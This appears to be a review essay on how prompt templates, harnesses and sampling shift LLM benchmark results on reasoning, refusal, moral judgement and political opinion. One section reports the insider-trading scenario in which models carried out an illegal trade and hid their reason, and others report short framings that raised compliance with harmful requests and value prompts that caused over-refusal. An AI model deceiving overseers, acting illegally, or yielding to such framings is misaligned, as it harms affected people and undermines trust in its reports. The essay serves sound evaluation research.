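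Comparing models by their best template scores is fair only if each model is tested with the same number of templates. If the standard deviation between templates is 4 points, the best of five templates scores on average about 5 points above the mean, and the best of 200 scores about 11 points above it. Two equally good models would then appear about 6 points apart because one developer tried more templates.

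*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) argues that published results should mainly report stable performance across repeated runs, because peak performance doesn't reflect what users experience. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 64 runs on every benchmark, but a test with 30 problems needs a different number of runs for a stable result than one with 198 questions. More runs reduce sampling noise, but if they all use the same template, they don't reduce its effect on the score.

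The same disagreement arises over the software around a model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and up to 62.7% with the standard setup.

The setups differ in much more than a template. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Rewording the instructions wouldn't restore reasoning that the software has discarded, so even an average over a hundred templates could miss the difference. The gap appeared at every level of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tested, including these four:

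| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The argument began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model did much better with compaction and reasoning retention turned on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives its official score as 7.8%. OpenAI argued that benchmarks always measure the technical setup along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

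Both positions are reasonable. The standard setup shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal software, and the adapted one shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both and labels them. The labels matter because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% figure, which came from the adapted setup. Comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard setup would combine the improvement in the model with the effect of changing the setup. On the standard setup alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

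## Templates in tests of refusal, moral judgement and values

The average-speed item has one correct option, so if a model's answer moves from B to C, the evaluator knows that it got worse. Tests of values and opinions usually have no correct answer. If a model agrees that "all authority should be questioned" under one template and disagrees under another, neither answer is an error, and the evaluator has no obvious reason to report one over the other. Refusal tests have a correct answer for clearly harmful requests, which a model should refuse, but many of their requests are borderline.

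A template can also change the situation that the model is judging. Suppose an item asks whether it is acceptable to read someone else's messages, and the template begins "You are the parent of a nine-year-old". The persona adds facts that matter to the answer, so a different verdict may be reasonable, whereas the solution to a physics problem is the same whoever reads it.

Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether models' verdicts on everyday dilemmas changed with the way the story was told and with the evaluation instructions. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after small surface edits but flipped when the story changed point of view. Some of those flips are defensible, because the narrator's perspective may be relevant evidence about what happened. Flips caused by the evaluation instructions are harder to defend,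 because the story stays the same. The study used three sets of instructions, which differed in layout and in whether the model had to choose from fixed verdicts. Only 35.7% of model-dilemma pairs got the same verdict under all three.

### Short framings and harmful requests

An experiment published in 2026 measured how one or two added sentences affect refusals. It tested six models, a small and a large one from each of three families, on the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The ten conditions were the unchanged request and nine short framings, such as flattery, urgency, a threat, or an instruction to sound like an expert. Each condition ran 16 times at temperature 0.7, and an LLM judge decided whether the model had complied. The table shows the change in compliance rate relative to the unchanged request.

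| Model family | Expert framing | Range for the other eight framings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (open-weight) | −30.0% | −40.7% to −27.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | +18.5% | −34.4% to +5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | +40.5% | −36.3% to +0.7% |

On average over the six models, only expert framing reliably raised compliance. But for the GPT models, all nine framings, including an instruction to take a deep breath, lowered compliance by roughly a third. The 30% fall under expert framing therefore probably has little to do with expertise. Any added sentence may have made these models more cautious, or the compliance rate for the unchanged requests may have been unusually high.

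These percentages are relative changes, which makes them hard to translate into risk. A 40% increase could take a model from 5% compliance to 7%, or from 50% to 70%.

Each framing had only one wording, so the 16 repeats don't show how much the wording matters. The expert framing also asked for rigour and precision, so the persona may not have caused the whole effect. The judge was the larger of the two GPT models in the test, and it might have rated an answer in an expert's tone as more compliant than the same content in plainer language.

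The same experiment measured accuracy, but with a single run per condition. On GPQA Diamond, the nine framings lowered scores by 1.2% to 6.8%, while the typical standard error was 8.6%. On programming problems, the changes were also about the size of the error. A few scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell further, by up to 12.0% with the expert framing. These results are too noisy to show whether a framing that weakens refusals also changes what a model can do.

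### Refusals that vary under an unchanged prompt

A model can refuse a request on one run and comply on another, even when the prompt is the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the randomness in sampling). An LLM judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests drew responses with different labels.

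The share of requests whose label changes between runs rises with the number of runs. Across five runs, it was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

Some of the changes also come from how responses were labelled. When Larsen counted only responses on which two judges agreed, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the share from 24.9% to 11.4%, so many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance.

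Stability also depended on the type of request. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A model will therefore look less stable on a benchmark with many borderline requests than on one with flagrant requests.

A single run can still give a good estimate of an overall refusal rate. At temperature 1, one run disagreed with the majority verdict of five runs on about 5.8% of requests (51 of the 876). If those disagreements are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the overall rate is about 0.8 percentage points.

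This variation is the baseline for judging a change of template. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) does this for predicted survey answers. It compares the share of predictions that flip when the answer options are reversed, or when the persona changes from a bulleted profile to a sentence, with the share that flip between two seeds with the same prompt.

### Prompting techniques on moral tests

Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, compared prompting techniques on four tests:

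- ETHICS asks whether the behaviour in a short scenario is acceptable.
- ETHICS-Contrast makes small edits to 200 of those scenarios, half of which should reverse the verdict.
- Scruples asks who is at fault in a real personal conflict, with five possible answers.
- WildJailbreak mixes harmful requests in disguise with harmless ones that look suspicious.

The researchers count eleven techniques and report results for ten, three of which are in the table. Besides zero-shot, chain-of-thought and role prompts, the techniques include solved examples, planning first, self-correction, reasoning from stated values, and a five-step "thought experiment". The zero-shot prompt gives only the task and the output format.

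| Model | Scruples accuracy: zero-shot, chain-of-thought, role | Harmful requests answered: zero-shot, chain-of-thought, role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3%, 46.7%, 59.6% | 48.7%, 44.3%, 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6%, 60.0%, 60.5% | 10.0%, 15.5%, 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.8%, 31.7%, 47.9% | 74.1%, 70.3%, 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.3%, 48.8%, 57.2% | 69.1%, 65.0%, 20.8% |

On ETHICS, the same three techniques scored within about 2 points of each other for every model. They made much more difference on Scruples, where the role prompt raised accuracy by 6 to 13 points. "Accuracy" here means agreement with a Reddit community whose members are disproportionately young, male and Western, so the role prompt may have brought the models closer to that community's standards without improving their moral judgement more generally.

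The role prompt in *ProMoral-Bench* also sharply reduced the share of harmful requests that three of the models answered. Unlike the expert framing that raised compliance in Qwen models, this role tells the assistant what to value, so it is partly a safety instruction. When Thomas and colleagues replaced it with a "typical reasonable adult", GPT-4.1's compliance rate rose from 30% to 40%, which removed about half of the role prompt's benefit.

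They conclude that an explicit safety role is essential, but the evidence for this is weak. The reported rates are consistent with a sample of about 120 harmful requests. If the two runs were independent, a 10-point difference on a sample that size would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 points.

A low compliance rate can also come from refusing too much. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason from stated values reduced the share of harmful requests it answered from 69% to 11%, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 1% to 31%. Any comparison of templates on refusal therefore needs both the rate of answering harmful requests and the rate of refusing harmless ones.

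*ProMoral-Bench* combines competence and safety in an index from 0 to 1. Prompts with solved examples scored 0.80, role prompts 0.76, zero-shot prompts 0.50, and the thought experiment 0.22. Thomas and colleagues conclude that short, structured prompts work better than long deliberation. Two features of the study may exaggerate this contrast. The solved examples come from the same datasets as the test items, as the researchers acknowledge, so they teach the model those datasets' standards. The index also rescales every test so that the worst result counts as 0 and the best as 1. The thought experiment trailed zero-shot by about 10 points on ETHICS and 18 on Scruples, and the rescaling helps turn those gaps into competence scores of 0.13 and 0.85.

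The researchers also tried a few alternative wordings. When they replaced "think step by step" with a different phrase, GPT-4.1's score rose by one point on the original scenarios and fell by one point on the edited ones. The gap between the two scores grew from 2 to 4 points, which the researchers describe as doubled brittleness. With 200 scenarios, each one-point change is a net difference of two items, from a single run.

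When a test has no reference answer, stable verdicts are a poor substitute for one. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that its developers trained on moral argument. Measured by option order alone, the model improved, since reversing the options flipped its verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. But it still sided with whoever told the story about as often (45.3% before and 44.0% after), and it accepted the user's framing more often.

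### An insider-trading scenario in 200 wordings

In November 2023, Scheurer and colleagues published a scenario in which a model acting as a trader under pressure receives inside information. GPT-4 often traded on the information and then hid its reason for the trade. Evaluators have since reused the prompt, so it is a good case for studying how much a measured rate of misconduct depends on a single prompt.

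Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* reports a test with 200 rewritten versions: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Each model answered each version 100 times, and a violation meant carrying out the illegal trade. Four patterns emerged:

- Claude Sonnet 4 never committed a violation.
- LLaMA 2 committed more violations as prompts got longer, and the published prompt didn't stand out from others of its length.
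- Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 and two Mistral models did worst on the published prompt and on versions of similar length.
- Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 had violation rates close to zero on much shorter prompts, but about 31% and over 85% on the published one.

Qwen 3's rate was also very low on much longer prompts. Aithos reports near-perfect refusal by LLaMA 3.3 on these prompts in one passage, but high and variable violation rates in another.

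The proposed explanation for the last pattern is that Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 may have seen the prompt during training, together with descriptions of a model breaking the law, since both finished training after the prompt appeared. They could have learned from this to continue the prompt with the behavior described.

Exposure to the published prompt during training could explain these results, but it isn't the only possibility. Some older models also did worst near the published wording, even though their training data ends before it was published. For those models, Aithos suggests that the prompt happens to combine length, structure and framing in a way that elicits violations. The same could be true of the newer models. If Qwen 3 had memorised the exact text, it should have done worst on the original, but it did about as badly on new versions of similar length. A model could have learned the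 general scenario instead, but then it's unclear why much longer versions produced so few violations.

Selection is another possible explanation. Researchers who want to demonstrate misconduct have reason to publish a prompt that produces it, and rewriting such a prompt will tend to make it less effective. The much shorter versions may also leave out some of the pressure that the original builds up, and so describe an easier situation.

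Researchers could help separate these explanations by developing a new scenario that reliably produces violations, keeping it private, and writing 200 versions of it. If models still did worst on the original wording, exposure wouldn't be needed to explain the peak. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the published prompt in its training data and one without.

Whatever the cause, LLaMA 3.3's violation rate of over 85% on the published prompt shows that the model will usually carry out an illegal trade under at least one realistic description of the situation. That matters even if other descriptions produce lower rates. The rate doesn't estimate how often the model would trade illegally in real use, because the prompt isn't a sample of the situations that arise there.

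A low violation rate under one wording may not hold under another. Zero violations in 100 runs would put the true rate for that wording below about 3%, with 95% confidence, but Qwen 3's rate went from almost zero to about 31% when the wording changed. Claude Sonnet 4 had no violations across all 200 versions, which is much stronger evidence, although they all describe one offence in one setting.

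### Political questionnaires

The Political Compass Test asks people to agree or disagree with 62 propositions, with no neutral option, and scores them from −10 to 10 on an economic axis and a social axis. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models and found that ten used prompts designed to force a choice.

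The researchers then removed the pressure to choose and gave the propositions and options to ten models. Every model failed to choose an option at least some of the time, and four never chose one. In a sample of these invalid responses, 63% argued for both sides and 95% included a statement that the model couldn't hold opinions. Forcing a choice therefore changes more than the format, because it replaces the model's usual response with a position.

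They then tested ten paraphrases of the opening question on the two models that complied most. Replacing a question about how GPT-3.5 "perceives" the propositions with an instruction to state its opinion moved its position from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), which is further than the distance between the test's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. The model stayed in the same quadrant but gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions. When they asked for a short text, such as a blog post, instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions and never switched the other way.

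Greedy decoding may exaggerate such contradictions. Suppose a model agrees with a proposition with probability 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another. Repeated sampling produces similar mixtures of answers for the two wordings, but with greedy decoding the model always agrees under the first and always disagrees under the second. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 300 prompt configurations each and observed this effect in the larger ones. When they lowered the temperature, the total variation stayed about the same, but more of it came from differences between prompts and less from differences between repeated answers to the same prompt. Röttger and colleagues used temperature 0, so some of their contradictions may reflect similarly small differences in probability.

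A score near the centre can also mislead. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about (0, 4.4), which looks authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues removed this artefact by averaging over reversed options and labels, but a model whose answers don't depend on the propositions then scores (0, 0) and looks moderate. They therefore checked whether each model's answers to individual propositions leaned in a consistent direction. The smallest Gemma model's answers leaned towards the libertarian left exactly half the time, as they would by chance, so its central score reflects a lack of response to the content rather than a centrist view.

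Opinion questions seem to be somewhat more sensitive than factual ones. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) applied the same seven kinds of prompt change to three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions. On average, the most common answer accounted for 84.9% of a factual question's variants and 78.7% of an opinion question's. Reordering the options had by far the largest effect, with figures of 48.5% and 32.8%. The 48.5% is surprisingly low for questions with fixed answers, possibly because the software compared some answers by letter after the letters had changed places. Excluding reordering, the averages are 91.0% and 86.3%, so a smaller gap remains.

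The choice of technique can reverse a conclusion about whose values a model reflects. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared models' answers with people's answers in the World Values Survey. The table shows the mean squared difference between Mistral 7B's answers and the American averages, with all answers rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Prompt | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
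|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.188 | 0.022 |

Chain-of-thought doubled the difference with greedy decoding and roughly halved it with sampling. For comparison, the difference between the United States and Britain is 0.009, and between Germany and Iran 0.069. The same model can therefore look fairly close to American opinion or much further from it than German opinion is from Iranian opinion. Even in the best match, the model's answers to different questions were related to each other in ways unlike those of any human population in the comparison, a flaw that averages conceal.

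Researchers disagree about whether people answer more consistently than models. Röttger and colleagues say that models are clearly much less stable, and Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, say that people don't change their answers to these tests when the framing changes. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) considers the comparison unsettled, citing evidence that order and wording also shift people's moral judgements. That is the safer view, especially since Li and colleagues gave people and models the same instructions and found that new labels changed both groups' ratings by about the same amount.

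### Templates from real requests

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models the way people use them and limiting claims about values to the setting tested. An overlapping team followed this advice in *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), which measures the stance a model takes when a user asks for writing help.

The researchers filtered 1.77 million opening messages from real chatbot conversations down to about 8,700 requests for writing on political subjects. Four annotators replaced the subject of each request with a slot and removed any words that favoured one side. They kept the original spelling and punctuation, so one template reads "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". This produced 3,916 different templates, which the researchers combined with 212 issues in neutral, positive and negative versions.

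They tested eight models on 1,000 of the templates, with five responses per prompt at temperature 1, and used an LLM to classify the stance of each response. With neutral versions of the 212 issues, every model had a majority stance on at least 156. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180, and on 69 of those it was neutral or ambivalent.

This is consistent with the unstable questionnaire results. A majority stance requires only half of the responses to agree, so a model can have a clear tendency on an issue even if a large minority of templates produce something else. Testing a thousand templates shows how common each kind of response is, which a single template can't show.

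The positive and negative versions change the request itself, so the user has asked for the change of stance. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly positive texts on 167 issues when asked for positive ones, and mostly negative texts on 197 when asked for negative ones. Its default tendencies still had some influence, since the more often it wrote only positive things about an issue when the request was neutral, the less often it wrote only negative things when asked to.
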